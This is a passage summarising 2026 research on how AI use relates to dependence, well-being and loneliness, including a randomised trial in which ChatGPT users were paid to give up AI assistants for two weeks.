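A month may be too short for either harm or benefit to build up. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) questioned 114 adults again a year after an earlier experiment. The participants' average score for dependence on AI had risen from 6.33 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20, while their positive attitudes to AI had declined. Their stated motivation to use AI and their negative attitudes to it had also fallen, so the pattern only partly resembles wanting without liking. AI products also changed a lot during that year, and there was no comparison group that went without them.

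How often people used AI was a poor predictor of who developed problems. The reasons they had given a year earlier for using it did predict later problems. Using AI to manage feelings or get through difficulties explained most of that link, but a log of visits would not show people's reasons or how they used it.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of companions predicts lower well-being, apparently because users spend less time with other people. Without random assignment, it is hard to rule out that people who were already withdrawing turned to a companion.

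Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, came closer to a removal test. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, in the control group, for one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group, and the two-week group met others in person more often. Their emotional state, wider well-being and working time did not change significantly.

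Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only about 3 per cent of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the break they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. A chatbot may therefore make people a little lonelier even if it isn't designed to befriend them, because it is useful enough that they stop asking one another for help.

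The effect is small, and the trial has weaknesses. Like the Facebook and Instagram trial, it admitted only people who would accept a modest payment to stop using AI, in this case $40 a week. About 26 per cent of the control group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of those who gave up AI for two weeks. A reanalysis that allowed for this difference gave similar results.

Two weeks after the trial ended, the people who had taken the longer break were still less lonely than the others, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also said they were using AI less, but among those who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between the two groups. If the records are representative, most people who took the longer break had gone back to using ChatGPT about as much as the others, even though the break seems to have helped them.
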